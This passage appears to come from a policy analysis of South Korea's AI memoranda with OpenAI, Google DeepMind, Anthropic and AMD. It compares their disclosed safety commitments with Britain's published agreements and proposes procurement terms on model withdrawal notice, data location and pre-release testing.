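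Separate agreements can also suit what each company does best. Google has scientific models, Anthropic can help test AI agents, and AMD needs partners for its software. fnnews' *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026), a newspaper editorial, welcomed the move from chips and data centres towards joint work on models, science and talent. It urged the government to seek these benefits "while safeguarding technological sovereignty", and expressed hope that Hassabis would support Korea's efforts to build its own model. Google has little reason to help, since that model would compete with Gemini.

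The disadvantage is that people outside the negotiations cannot easily compare the terms. The table lists what the government and companies have disclosed about the science ministry's four memoranda and related work.

| Company | Signed | Safety and security work | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Access to advanced models for government security work, arranged separately | None announced |
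| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Research on safeguards and test methods | Working group every quarter |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Model tests in Korean, simulated attacks on AI agents | None announced |
| AMD | July 2026 | A separate plan for a contest on robots' safety around people | Steering committee |

Anthropic has agreed to tests of its models in Korean. There is no sign that OpenAI has, although far more Koreans use ChatGPT than Claude. None of the three model developers has publicly promised to warn Korean public bodies before it withdraws a model, or to let Korea's AI Safety Institute test each new one before release. Their commercial contracts may cover notice and data, but a hospital and a ministry could get different terms from the same company. The AI Framework Act applies to everyone, but it mostly concerns the risks of AI products and what companies tell users, not whether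 a supplier must keep providing a service.

Britain also signs separate memoranda with AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. It published both texts, which are short and non-binding. Researchers and members of parliament can therefore see what the government promised and ask later whether anything came of it, though publication did not give Britain better terms. South Korea could publish its memoranda too without changing how it negotiates.

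Common conditions would be harder to agree on. A market leader might refuse terms that a weaker competitor would accept, and a government that insisted on the same terms for every company might end up with very modest ones. The government would have more influence as a customer than as a research partner. If "AI for All" buys foreign models for public services, the contracts could require six months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model, limit where personal data goes, and give the AI Safety Institute time to test new versions. Korean suppliers would have to meet the same conditions, which would make it difficult for Washington to call the terms discriminatory.
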